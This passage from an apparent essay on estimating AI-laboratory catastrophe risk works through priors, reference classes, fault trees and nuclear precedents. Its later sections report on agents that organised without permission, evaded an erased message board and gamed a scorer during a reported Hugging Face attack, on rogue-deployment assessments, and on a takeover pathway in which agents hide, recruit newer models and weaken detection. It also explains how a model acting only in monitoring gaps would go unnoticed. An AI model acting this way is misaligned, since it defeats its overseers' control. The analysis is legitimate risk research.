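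Using a cautious upper bound for one rate can make a later estimate of risk too low. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, describe a newborn, the daughter of one of them, who was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three puts the false-positive rate at no more than 1 in 4,300, and using that figure gives a 1.8% chance that she had the rare disorder. Their best estimate of the false-positive rate, 1 in 14,000, gives 5.3%. An AI laboratory would make the same mistake if its monitor had never raised a false alarm and staff used the upper bound on the false-alarm rate to judge whether its first alarm was real.

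### How much the prior matters

Winkler and colleagues recommend a Bayesian calculation, which produces an estimate as well as a bound. It starts from a prior, a distribution that assigns a probability to each possible rate before anyone looks at the record. For a rate λ, a convenient choice is the gamma distribution, whose density is proportional to

λ^(a−1) exp(−bλ).

Its mean is a/b, and it carries roughly the same information as having already seen a events in b laboratory-years. Bayes' rule multiplies this density by the chance of the record, which is exp(−λn) for n laboratory-years without a catastrophe. The result is proportional to

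λ^(a−1) exp(−(b + n)λ).

This is another gamma distribution, with b + n in place of b, so the mean falls from a/b to a/(b + n). The table applies the formula to fifty laboratory-years without a catastrophe. The last column accounts for the remaining uncertainty about λ.

| What the prior is worth | Mean rate before | Mean rate after | 95% upper limit after | Chance of a catastrophe in the next 50 laboratory-years |
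|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 event in almost no exposure | Very high | 2% | 6% | 50% |
| Half an event in almost no exposure | Very high | 1% | 3.8% | 29% |
| 1 event in 10 laboratory-years | 10% | 1.7% | 5% | 45% |
| 1 event in 1,000 laboratory-years | 0.1% | 0.095% | 0.29% | 4.5% |
| 1 event in 10,000 laboratory-years | 0.01% | 0.00995% | 0.03% | 0.5% |

The same record is compatible with both a 50% and a 0.5% chance of catastrophe over the next fifty laboratory-years. It greatly changes the estimate only for someone who initially thought catastrophe quite likely. Someone who starts at 0.1% ends at 0.095%, and would need 1,000 clean laboratory-years to halve the estimate.

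Statisticians often choose a prior equivalent to almost no data so that their opinions don't affect the result. The first two rows both use common priors of this kind, but the mean rate in one is twice that in the other. Winkler and colleagues found the same problem with a new contrast agent, a substance that makes X-ray images clearer. None of the first 167 patients had a serious reaction, but the 95% upper limit on the risk ranged from almost zero to 1.8%, depending on which supposedly neutral prior they used.

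They preferred a prior based on what doctors already knew. An older agent had caused serious reactions in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and including that record lowered the upper limit to 0.11%. AI laboratories have no comparable record. A prior of one catastrophe in 1,000 laboratory-years would match the top of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range for pandemics from pathogen laboratories, but using it assumes that the two kinds of laboratory are about equally dangerous.

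### Where a prior could come from

A prior usually comes from a reference class, a set of past cases that someone judges comparable. Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, the widest survey of such classes for AI, estimates the chance that superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI) causes human extinction. For each class, it averages several measures of how often the worst outcome occurs, weighting each by how relevant the author judges it to be. The table gives the results for a fifty-year period.

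| Reference class | What it measures | Range | Weighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly intelligent or invasive species | Share of other species driven extinct | 0 to 67% | 6.7% |
| Earlier threatening inventions | Chance of extinction per invention, with none observed | 0.6% to 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | Almost 0 to 58.5% | 2.3% |
| AI systems so far | Chance of an incident that kills 8 billion people | 0 to 0.1% | 0.07% |
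| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids | Chance of human extinction | 0 to 0.06% | 0.005% |

Across different ways of reading and combining the classes, the mean chance of extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, a factor of more than 1,000. The overall arithmetic mean is about 4%. The geometric mean, which gives less influence to a few high values, is about 0.03%.

Choices made within a reference class can affect the estimate as much as the choice of class. About half of all species of large animals died out after humans arrived. If humans are the only relevant intelligent species, the estimate is 50%. Dividing by the eight species of great ape, because the others caused no known extinctions, gives 6%, and dividing by 450 primate species gives 0.1%.

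The estimate from earlier inventions is also based on a record with zero events. If N threatening inventions have not caused extinction, the prior that Freitas-Groff uses gives a 1/(2 + 2N) chance that the next one will. The result depends on how the same history is divided. Grouping similar inventions into about nine categories gives 5%, while counting some 81 inventions separately gives 0.6%.

Data on AI accidents do not yet help estimate the risk of extinction. Freitas-Groff fitted several statistical distributions to the deaths in a database of AI incidents and extrapolated them to 8 billion deaths. Normal distributions, which make extreme events very rare, gave a yearly chance of zero. A Pareto distribution, which allows for occasional enormous events, gave a yearly chance of up to 1 in 10,000. None of the distributions passed a test of fit, and Freitas-Groff considers this class of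 incidents uninformative about extinction.

Critics call this kind of exercise "reference-class tennis", in which each side picks the reference class that suits it. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others and that the comparison shows what a person must believe to reach a high or low figure. Someone who expects AI to affect humans as humans affected other animals should worry far more than someone who compares AI with asteroids. This helps locate a disagreement, but it does not settle which comparison is right. The figures also cover extinction from superhuman AI by any route, so they cannot be used directly as a rate of laboratory accidents.

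Historical disasters are another reference class. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* finds that the chance of a catastrophe killing a fraction r of humanity is roughly proportional to 1/r, at least when r is 1% or more. This implies a 5% chance in 25 years of an event that kills a tenth of humanity. All 17 fast events on its full list that killed at least 1% of humanity were wars, famines or epidemics. Records are probably less complete for earlier centuries, and there have been fewer catastrophes since about 1960, so the long-run average may not describe the present.

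The post also answers the objection that modern technology makes old base rates meaningless. Many technologies have appeared and none has directly caused a catastrophe of this size, so newness alone does not put AI far above the base rate. A better reason for concern is that AI shares features with things that did cause catastrophes. It can copy itself, as a pathogen does, and AI systems may learn to coordinate, as armies do. This argument raises the estimate for AI, but the size of the increase cannot be calculated from the historical count.

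Accidental pandemics are a closer comparison because they result from research accidents. One simple forecast counts the 1977 influenza as a widely accepted case of research gone wrong and COVID-19, whose origin is disputed, as a possible second. It measures exposure by the amount of risky research instead of by years, using reported laboratory accidents, the building of BSL-4 laboratories and the number of virology papers, which together fit growth of about 2.5% a year. Starting from an uninformative prior, the forecast gives a 56% chance of at least one accidental pandemic in the ten years from 2024 if there has been one before, and 76% if there have been two.

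Counting one disputed event changes the answer by 20 percentage points. The method would suit AI, with hours of agent work in place of virology papers, but the count of AI events is zero and outsiders do not know how many hours agents have worked.

Another approach is to work out how a catastrophe might unfold. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) scores the pathways by which AI could cause one, but states that the scores cannot be converted into a probability without an explicit model and supporting evidence. Analysing pathways can show where a safeguard is missing, but estimating the risk this way still requires a probability for each step.

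### No disaster so far, so the rate is low

People often treat the absence of a disaster as evidence that AI research is safe. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. No AI laboratory has caused a catastrophe.
2. Laboratories have done enough risky work that a high rate would probably have caused one.
3. Future work will be no more dangerous per laboratory-year than past work.
4. If a catastrophe had happened, people would be here to observe it.

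The conclusion is that the rate is low.

The claim that no catastrophe has happened is fairly reliable for deaths, because an accident that killed more than 50 people would be hard to miss, although investigators might not trace it to a laboratory. It is less reliable for financial damage, because a billion dollars of losses spread over thousands of companies could go unnoticed for a while. Anthropic's January break-in, which was much smaller, went unnoticed for seven months.

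Whether there have been enough laboratory-years without a catastrophe to infer that the risk is low depends on what "low" means. Fifty such years are good evidence against a risk of 10% per laboratory-year, which would produce that record less than 1% of the time, but poor evidence against a risk of 1%, which would produce it 61% of the time. Those who infer low risk from the record can fairly say that it refutes predictions of a catastrophe within a few years at the first generation of laboratories. It cannot show that the risk is as low as the public expects from other industries, such as nuclear power.

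The weakest premise is that future work will be no more dangerous than past work. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) defines catastrophe as an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Its hazard rate, the monthly risk of catastrophe if none has occurred so far, rises as models become more capable. The paper separates the danger of having a model of a given capability in the world from the danger of training a stronger one whose properties nobody yet knows. A record without catastrophe covers only the models that laboratories have already trained.

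The bound is weaker if the danger has been rising. Suppose the rate at each of the ten laboratories doubled every year during the five years without a catastrophe. The early years would then have carried little risk, so they provide little evidence about the current rate. The 95% upper bound on the latest year's rate becomes about 15% per laboratory-year, compared with 6% under a constant rate, and the bound for the coming year is 31%. Next year would carry slightly more risk than the previous five years combined. If risk grew 4.6-fold a year, in line with Epoch AI's estimate of the growth in capacity to run agents, next year would carry about 3.6 times as much risk as those five years combined.

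The risk per unit of work may fall as laboratories learn, even while the amount of work grows. The pandemic forecast offers some support for this. If research caused the 1977 pandemic and the risk per unit of research had stayed constant, the chance of two or more accidental pandemics by now would be more than 90%. Only one has happened, unless research also caused COVID-19, which suggests that the work became safer. However, virology grew by only a few per cent a year, and its safety practices had decades to improve. AI laboratories would have to improve much faster to offset their growth, and we cannot tell from the absence of catastrophes whether they have.

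### Whether survivors can learn from survival

The remaining premise is that people would be here to observe a catastrophe. Nobody can observe their own extinction, so every living person finds a history without one, however dangerous the world has been. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) points out that people cannot find traces of a past catastrophe that would have prevented their existence, even though one that large could still happen. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) concludes that the historical record systematically understates the frequency of catastrophes that destroy observers.

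Ćirković and colleagues illustrate the effect with an invented example. Suppose a devastating event, such as a supervolcanic eruption, has a 50% chance of happening in each period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving each event. Periods without an eruption make up 50% of all outcomes, periods with an eruption that humanity survives make up 5%, and humanity dies out in the other 45%. Survivors will therefore tend to find eruptions in only 5 of every 55 periods, or 1 in 11, although the true chance is 5.5 times higher.

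Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts this arithmetic but rejects the conclusion. Survivors need to infer how likely it is that the true chance is 50%, given what they see, whereas the arithmetic only shows what they would see if it were 50%. They also have to take into account that they would have been very unlikely to survive for long if eruptions were so common.

Suppose, for example, that the survivors look back over 22 periods and find two eruptions. They compare two possible values for the true chance of an eruption per period, 1 in 2 and 1 in 11. Surviving all 22 periods is about 79,000 times more likely if the chance is 1 in 11. Among worlds that survive, finding exactly two eruptions is about 15 times more likely if the chance is 1 in 2. Together, these results favour 1 in 11 by about 5,000 to one, so the observed frequency of 2 in 22 is a good guide to the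 true chance. In Thomas's view, the argument for an anthropic shadow includes the factor of 15 but omits the factor of 79,000.

Supporters of the anthropic shadow often compare survivors to someone who fishes using a net with wide holes and catches only large fish. The catch is no evidence about small fish, because the net could not have held any. Thomas replies that this depends on why the net has wide holes. If someone who knew the pond had designed the net to catch every fish, the wide holes would be evidence that the pond has no small fish. Humanity's long survival is likewise evidence about the dangers it faced, even though nobody could have observed human extinction.

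Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies the Earth's history and whose existence does not depend on it. The Martian could have found a dead planet, so nobody would object if she took the Earth's survival as evidence that fatal eruptions are rare. A human who knows the same facts has the same evidence, except that he knows he is the human and not the Martian, and Thomas sees no reason why that should change the estimate.

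This reasoning depends on how people should assign probabilities when they don't know which observer they are, and Thomas expects that step to remain controversial. *Against Anthropic Shadow* challenges the objection on the same step, arguing that the effect appears only under a very specific choice of which observers to count. Bostrom himself has argued that conclusions of this kind should be taken seriously only if they hold under different choices.

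The dispute over whether survival counts as ordinary evidence matters only for extinction, because an accident that killed 60 people or caused $1 billion of damage would leave plenty of people to record it. Even if Thomas is right that survival does count, fifty laboratory-years without extinction are still consistent with an extinction rate as high as 6% per laboratory-year.

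## From an incident to a catastrophe

Engineers who have no record of a catastrophe can split it into steps, some of which happen often enough to measure. They then multiply:

rate of initiating incidents × chance that every safeguard fails × chance that the result is catastrophic.

An initiating incident is the first departure from normal work, such as a model in a closed test attacking an outside computer. Nuclear engineers have done the most to develop a method for estimating how likely such an incident is to become a catastrophe, called probabilistic risk assessment. Its weak point is estimating the probability that all the safeguards fail, because safeguards often fail together.

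### Fault trees and event trees

A fault tree starts from an unwanted event and works back to its causes. An "or" gate joins causes when any one of them would be enough, and their probabilities roughly add if they are small. An "and" gate joins causes when all of them are necessary, and their probabilities multiply if they are independent.

Suppose the unwanted event is that a model under test attacks an outside computer. An "and" gate joins three conditions: the model can reach the internet, it attacks a real system once it can, and the software meant to block the attack fails to do so. The first condition has an "or" gate below it, because the model can reach the internet if a technician left a connection open or if it found a flaw in an internal service that has access. If those two causes occur in 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000 runs, the model can reach the internet in about 1.5 runs per 1,000.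 If it attacks in one in 20 of those, and the software fails to block one attack in ten, the result is 7.5 attacks per million runs. A laboratory with 270,000 runs a year would expect about two attacks a year.

An event tree starts with the initiating incident and branches at each safeguard, depending on whether the safeguard works. Each path ends in an outcome with its own rate. The table follows the worst path from those two attacks a year. All the probabilities are assumptions for illustration.

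| Step on the worst path | Chance of this step | Rate per laboratory-year |
|---|---|---|
| A model under test attacks an outside computer | | 2 |
| The laboratory does not stop the run in time | 1 in 2 | 1 |
| The effects pass to other organisations through shared software | 1 in 5 | 0.2 |
| Nobody outside the laboratory contains them within a day | 1 in 10 | 0.02 |
| The harm passes California's threshold for a catastrophe | 1 in 1,000 | 0.00002 |

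The other paths end in smaller events. In half the attacks, the laboratory stops the run. In most of the rest, the damage is limited to one victim, or the operator of the shared software removes the harmful file, as PyPI did. The worst path leads to one catastrophe per 50,000 laboratory-years.

The later figures in the table have less evidence behind them. Two attacks a year is within the range of 0.7 to 7 that Anthropic's searches suggest. The 1 in 5 chance of spread through shared software is based on one case, the malicious package on PyPI. No evidence supports the 1 in 1,000 figure. If it were 1 in 10, the same tree would give one catastrophe in 500 laboratory-years. The tree covers only accidents that begin in a test, so a full estimate needs to add the results of separate trees for training faults and for internal use of models.

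### When safeguards fail together

If four safeguards each fail one time in ten and are independent, all four fail together one time in 10,000. Now suppose there is also a 1% chance of a common-cause failure, one fault that disables all of them at once. The chance that all four fail becomes

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0101,

which is about a hundred times higher. Almost all of it comes from the common cause, so improving the individual safeguards barely helps. If each failed only one time in 100, the independent part would fall to 1 in 100 million, but the total would still be about 1%. A fifth safeguard would help only if the shared fault left it working.

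Engineers often describe common causes by the share of each safeguard's failures that also disable the others, written β. If each of four similar safeguards has a failure probability p, the chance that all four fail is about

βp + ((1 − β)p)⁴.

With p = 0.1 and β = 0.1, this gives 1.007%, almost the same as the example above. For industrial equipment, engineers commonly use values of β between about 1% and 10%, based partly on records of equipment that failed together. AI laboratories have published no comparable records.

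Safeguards can also fail together without a shared fault, if some situations are hard for all of them. Suppose there are four safeguards, and one attempt in ten comes from a model skilled enough to defeat each of them 90% of the time, while other attempts defeat each one about 1% of the time. Tests of any single safeguard would show a failure rate of about one in ten. But the skilled model gets past all four in 66% of its attempts, so the overall chance is about 6.6%, or 1 in 15. Multiplying the four measured rates would understate that chance by a factor of more than 600. This effect matters more for AI than for machinery because laboratories keep replacing their models with more capable ones, which raises the share of attempts that are hard for every safeguard to stop.

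The 2026 incidents contain examples of both. OpenAI lists weaknesses in shared infrastructure among the causes of the Hugging Face attack. Many agents used the same store of software packages, which had a route to the internet, so the barrier between agents and the barrier around them both depended on it. The investigation afterwards had a similar problem. METR and Redwood Research used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to help read the transcripts, and according to Platformer they could not rule out that it had misled them. They noticed no lies but were not confident they would have. If a laboratory's agents and the models that check on them were trained similarly, they may share unwanted tendencies.

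### Nuclear power as a test of the method

Nuclear reactors are the best test because engineers calculated the risk of a core melt before reactors had much of a track record. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Reactor Safety Study of 1975, led by the MIT engineer Norman Rasmussen, combined fault trees and event trees for two American plants. It estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the nuclear equivalent of a laboratory-year.

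A review group under the physicist Harold Lewis reported in 1978 that the method was sound but that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The group could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low. In January 1979 the commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. Two months later, a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after a relief valve stuck open and operators, misreading their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling. American power reactors had run for fewer than 500 reactor-years by then, so at the study's rate the chance of a core melt was at most about 2.5%.

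The longer record is less damaging to the study. Reactors worldwide have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so a rate of 1 in 20,000 predicts about one core-melt accident. There have been three well-known ones, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. Three or more would occur by chance about 8% of the time, so the record does not clearly contradict the calculation. Three reactors melted at Fukushima, and counting all five melted cores as independent events would reduce that chance to about 0.4%. But the Fukushima meltdowns were not independent, since a single tsunami caused all three, and the calculation for each reactor had to allow for that kind of cause.

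The comparison is also imperfect because the study covered American designs, and Chernobyl's was very different. Several earlier and smaller reactors also had partial melts, and including them would raise the observed rate. The United States alone had one core melt in roughly 5,000 reactor-years, when the expected number was 0.25. With that expected number, there is about a 22% chance of at least one melt.

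In some of the worst nuclear events, a common cause disabled several safeguards at once. At Browns Ferry in Alabama in 1975, a worker using a candle to look for air leaks set fire to the insulation around electrical cables, and the fire disabled many of one reactor's safety systems. At Fukushima in 2011, the tsunami flooded nearly all the emergency generators and much of the equipment that distributed their power, so having several generators gave little protection.

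### Scoring near misses

Lewis's group had also recommended analysing the partial failures already happening at reactors. The commission set up the Accident Sequence Precursor programme in 1979 to do this. A precursor is a near miss for a core melt. Analysts put the event into the plant's event tree, mark the failed safeguards as failed, and leave the others at their normal failure probabilities. The precursor's score is the resulting chance of core damage.

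In the example with four independent safeguards, an incident that disables two scores 1 in 100, because the other two would both fail that often. An incident that disables three scores 1 in 10. The programme records events that score at least 1 in a million and calls those that score at least 1 in 1,000 significant. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had corroded through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. The commission scored this condition at about 6 in 1,000, although nobody was hurt and the core was undamaged.

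Adding up the scores and dividing by the number of reactor-years gives an estimated accident rate. Minarick and Kukielka did this for events from 1969 to 1979 in their 1982 report for the programme. They screened about 19,400 incident reports, found 169 precursors, and estimated 1.7 to 4.5 cases of severe core damage per 1,000 reactor-years, which was 34 to 90 times the Reactor Safety Study's figure.

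The estimate seems to have been too high for the years that followed. American reactors have since run for more than 4,000 reactor-years without another core melt. At 1.7 per 1,000 reactor-years, there should have been about seven, and the chance of none would be about 0.1%. But plants changed their equipment and training after Three Mile Island, so the estimate may have been reasonable for the 1970s. Precursor scores can also count some risks twice, because when an event happens, analysts add its risk to trees that already allow for such events.

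An AI version would score each incident by the probability that it would have become a catastrophe. METR's catalogue of agent incidents is a partial basis for this because it ranks incidents in tiers by how much oversight would have caught them, but the tiers are not probabilities. To calculate these scores, a laboratory would need an event tree of its own systems and measured failure rates for the safeguards that still worked during the incident.

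### Anthropic's ratings of its own risk

Anthropic's risk reports come closer to such a tree than most published documents, but they express the result in words. In the company's pilot report, published in October, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) put the risk that a model's own misaligned actions would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". A model is misaligned when it acts on aims its developers would reject.

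Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) kept almost the same wording for what it called sabotage. The term covers a model that uses its access to an organisation's systems to raise the chance of a later catastrophe, whether on purpose or by mistake. The company gave priority to sabotage that could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by at least 50% relative to its existing level, for example from 10% to 15%, or from 1% to 1.5%. Anthropic did not give the starting likelihood or the chance of sabotage in any period.

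The wording then changed several times in six months. In April Anthropic rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview as higher than before but still "very low". In June Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of its report on Mythos 5 from "low" to "very low" to match the main text. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, the company raised the rating to "low" in August, citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

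The argument in the August report is structured as an event tree, as the blogger thezvi (2026) describes in a critique, *Anthropic Risk Report*. The report divides misalignment into the kinds Anthropic has seen, unknown kinds that would appear in most situations, and unknown kinds that would appear only in particular ones. For each, the risk is the chance that the misalignment occurs, times the harm expected if it does, times the share of that harm that safeguards would not prevent. The report then considers eight pathways, including neglecting or sabotaging safety research, planting flaws in code or training data for later models to use, copying the model's weights to outside computers, and interfering with government decisions.

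Anthropic supports its rating with eight claims. The most important is that its models probably could not plan and carry out harmful actions without leaving signs that the company would notice. Several other claims depend on this one because they rest on the absence of observed sabotage as evidence that there is none. Anthropic acknowledges that if the claim is false, many of the others fail too. One false premise can therefore invalidate several parts of a safety argument, just as a common cause can disable several safeguards.

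In one of those parts, Anthropic argues that a model trying to cause catastrophic harm would probably have to act, or at least reason about acting, many times, and that monitoring would catch at least one instance. Suppose the company checks a random quarter of a model's actions and recognises half of the harmful ones it checks. If the model takes 20 harmful actions, the chance of missing all of them is 0.875²⁰, or about 7%. But a model that acted only outside the monitoring's coverage would escape notice every time. According to thezvi, Anthropic concedes that a sufficiently aware model could in principle predict some of the gaps in that coverage.

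Thezvi argues that the total risk cannot be "very low", because Anthropic rates one part of it, the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, as "low". He also doubts that listing eight pathways and answering each covers the danger, because Anthropic chose the list and the answers together. Anthropic noticed that its models were reaching real websites during tests only after events at OpenAI prompted a search, so he questions whether it would notice something better hidden. He would call the overall risk "medium".

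In a later assessment of newer models, Anthropic explained that the rating reflected increased uncertainty after the incidents. Uncertainty can raise an expected risk even if the most likely value stays the same. For example, if someone was certain that a rate was 1 in 100,000 per laboratory-year but now thinks there is a 10% chance that it is 1 in 1,000, their expected rate rises to about 1 in 9,000.

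None of this specifies how large a "low" risk is. Ten laboratories working for ten years would have almost a 10% chance of at least one catastrophe if the risk were 0.1% per laboratory-year, and about a 0.1% chance if it were 0.001%. Either rate could be called low. Anthropic has not published a strict definition of its categories, so nobody can tell whether moving from "very low" to "low" means the risk doubled or rose a hundredfold.

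The rating rose even though it covered fewer kinds of event. In February, Anthropic included innocent mistakes by models in high-stakes situations. By thezvi's account, the August analysis leaves out honest mistakes and sloppy code, which are among the most likely sources of accidents.

### Starting an unauthorised deployment

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. This is one step on the path from an incident to a catastrophe. The four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, and to private information about how the companies used and monitored them.

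METR's assessment covered the agents' means (what harmful actions they could take), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether the companies' safeguards would let them succeed). METR concluded that agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment. They did not have the means to make one highly robust, so it probably would not have survived a serious effort to find it and shut it down. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust in the following months and tentatively planned another assessment for late 2026.

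"Plausibly" has the same problem as "low". If the three conditions were independent, the chance of a rogue deployment would be 0.1% if each condition had a 10% chance, and 12.5% if each had a 50% chance. But the conditions are probably linked, since a more capable agent would have better means and could find more opportunities.

The companies cooperated on terms that limited what METR could publish. Any of them could have silently left the exercise before approving the release of its private information. They could also have details removed, and METR mentioned a removal only when it considered the information highly relevant to its conclusions. To protect its working relationships, METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to the assessment. But the companies had no right to approve the final report, and METR considers this an improvement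 on earlier arrangements.

The Hugging Face attack four months later partly tested the finding. The agents were not fully a rogue deployment, because OpenAI had started them itself, but they organised without permission and set up a new message board after engineers had erased the old one. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm eight days after the break-in, which fits a judgement that agents could start something unauthorised but not keep it going for long. The attack did not test how long agents could keep going if they tried hard to hide from people, because these agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer and made little effort to avoid human notice.

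### How far the Hugging Face attack went

Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who co-wrote the investigation into the attack with two others, gave the most alarming assessment of it. She wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) that, compared with the cheating AI developers knew about six months earlier, the incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

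Cotra's 50% is a distance along a scale, not a probability. The scale starts at a typical case from early 2026, in which a single agent edits a test so that it passes or opens a file of answers it should not see. It ends at an AI takeover that begins with control of the AI company itself. Between these points, she compares how many agents take part, how well they cooperate, how ambitious and long-lasting their unwanted goals are, and how much they deceive. At Hugging Face, more than 1,000 agents worked together on projects that outlasted any one of them. Cotra was particularly surprised that some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, and that agents pressured one another to accept such sacrifices.

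Cotra thinks another jump of the same size could lead agents to try very hard to maintain a hidden deployment inside the company. She expected frontier agents to be capable of this within six months, by about the end of February 2027. They could then recruit newer, more capable models and weaken the systems meant to detect them. As the company handed over more of its work, the agents could come to control its operations and the development of its next models. By then governments and armies might depend on those models, which would make it possible to seize power by force. Cotra calls this sequence plausible but gives no probability for any step.

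The total probability of such a chain depends heavily on the probability of each step. If each of seven steps has a 50% chance once the previous ones have happened, the whole chain has a chance of about 0.8%. If each has a 90% chance, the total is about 48%. Completing some steps also makes others more likely, since agents that had disabled the monitoring would find the later steps easier. We can infer little about these conditional chances from a judgment that an incident went more than halfway, because the hardest step may still remain.

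One commenter on the post thought that most of the ways a takeover could succeed, such as a sudden coup by robots or the use of nuclear or biological weapons, were unlikely to be available within six months. Another pointed out that Cotra had forecast only the first step for that period. Others have argued that Cotra's scale has the wrong starting point. Ann Dooms, a professor at the Brussels university VUB, sees no malicious intentions in the attack. She says the agents took actions that raised their scores, and that inadequate scoring and detection let them do it.

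Some commentators had objected to dramatic readings before Cotra published hers. FAI's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) takes its title from a term the sociologist Charles Perrow coined after Three Mile Island. A normal accident is one that a system's complexity makes almost inevitable, because small failures combine in unforeseen ways. Lawfare argued that the most revealing part of the incident was OpenAI's account of it, which did not describe the failure as negligence or a badly configured test environment. In Scientific American, Joshua Saxe, who formerly worked on AI security at Meta, called the testing "totally normal". He still expected people to look back on the incident as a turning point, because models had become capable enough for a failed test to damage real systems.

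Dooms and Cotra disagree more about what the facts imply than about the facts themselves. Agents that pursue only a higher score can still do serious damage if hiding from people would raise that score. Redwood Research similarly argues that current agents could enable a later takeover even if most of them pursue only their immediate task, for example by leaving a lasting foothold inside a company for later models to use. This argument depends on the foothold surviving, and OpenAI's agents did not establish a lasting one.

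A precursor score would make the disagreement easier to state. Suppose the six incidents of 2026 in the earlier count came from ten laboratory-years of work, and five of them each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of becoming a catastrophe. If the Hugging Face incident had the same chance, the total is 0.0006, or 0.006% per laboratory-year. If its chance was 1 in 20, the rate is about 0.5% per laboratory-year, more than 80 times higher. Both sides can accept every number in the investigators' report and still differ by that much. The Institute for Security and Technology has tried to test the later steps. In 2025 it ran two tabletop exercises in which participants acted out a loss of control at an AI laboratory, and found that monitoring and response lagged well behind what current models could do.

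### When the argument itself may be wrong

Lipsitch and Inglesby's last objection to Fouchier, that a mistake in a calculation may matter more than its result, rests on a general formula. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, write the full probability of a catastrophe X as

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | ¬A) P(¬A),

where A means that the argument is sound and ¬A that it is not. P(X | A) is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound, which is the only figure a risk assessment provides.

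In one example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. Multiplying these gives a one in a million chance that the argument is flawed and a catastrophe happens, so the total risk is about a thousand times the report's figure.

The chance of a serious flaw is probably higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all journals received the scrutiny that leading ones get, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff, who have strong reasons to be careful, make dose errors with about 1% to 2% of the drugs they give. Dar and colleagues' safety argument for the Brookhaven collider had around 30 steps. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of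 an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, more than a million times the yearly risk they calculated.

A risk estimate can be wrong because of an error in the background theory, the model built from it, or the arithmetic. American physicists understood the relevant theory when they tested the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb in 1954, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. The bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. An event tree for an AI laboratory can similarly omit a pathway, even if the others are measured accurately.

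Anthropic's reasoning about covert abilities shows how much this can matter. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk is 1 in 100,000 per laboratory-year if its models lack such abilities and 1 in 100 if they have them, and that there is a 5% chance they do. The total is

0.95 × 0.00001 + 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0005,

or about 1 in 2,000. More careful work on the 1 in 100,000 would hardly change this. Better evidence about covert abilities could change it a great deal.

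Two ratings in Anthropic's February report rested on doubtful arguments. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the section on AI automating research did not adequately support its "very low" rating, though METR did not conclude that the risk was high. The other rating depended on a safeguard that, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, was partly switched off for eleven months. Anthropic later revised the February verdict. That rating concerned deliberate misuse, but an accident analysis that assumes a working monitor could be wrong for the same reason.

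Ord and colleagues accept that doubt about an argument can generally lower a risk estimate as easily as raise it. But an estimate of one in a billion can hardly fall, so nearly any mistake that matters would raise it. For a moderate risk the correction is negligible, perhaps changing 10% to 10.001%. The formula therefore barely affects a claim that an AI laboratory has a 5% yearly chance of catastrophe, but it is a serious problem for a claim of one in a million.

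They also apply the reasoning to their own paper. Even if there were a 90% chance that they were wrong and readers should take reports at face value, the 10% chance that they were right would raise a reported probability of one in a billion to about one in 10 million.

One proposed remedy for the chance that a safety argument is flawed is to add independent arguments. A safety study for the Large Hadron Collider argued that any black holes it made would evaporate, that stable ones would keep their electric charge, and that dangerous ones would already have destroyed old stars. Each later argument provides protection if the earlier ones fail. An AI laboratory gets a similar benefit from combining evidence about its models' intentions with separate evidence that its containment would hold against a hostile model, provided the two do not rely on the same monitor.

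Ord and colleagues also recommend checking a risk model against smaller, more common events. The event tree at the start of this section predicts 0.2 accidents per laboratory-year that spread through shared software, or four in twenty laboratory-years. If twelve happened instead, engineers would know, without waiting for a catastrophe, that some of the tree's early branches were wrong. The chance of twelve or more under the tree's assumptions is less than 1 in 1,000.

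## How laboratory practice changes the estimate

A laboratory controls many of the quantities in an event tree. It decides how many tests to run, who sets up the network, which safeguards stay on and whether anyone watches. To compare the effects of these decisions, the rate of serious accidents from testing can be written as a product of five factors:

test runs a year × chance that the environment is open by mistake × chance that the model attacks a real system if it is × chance that nobody stops the attack in time × chance that the attack then causes serious harm.

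Serious harm here means a catastrophe as California defines it. In the table, one factor changes at a time and the others stay at their middle values.

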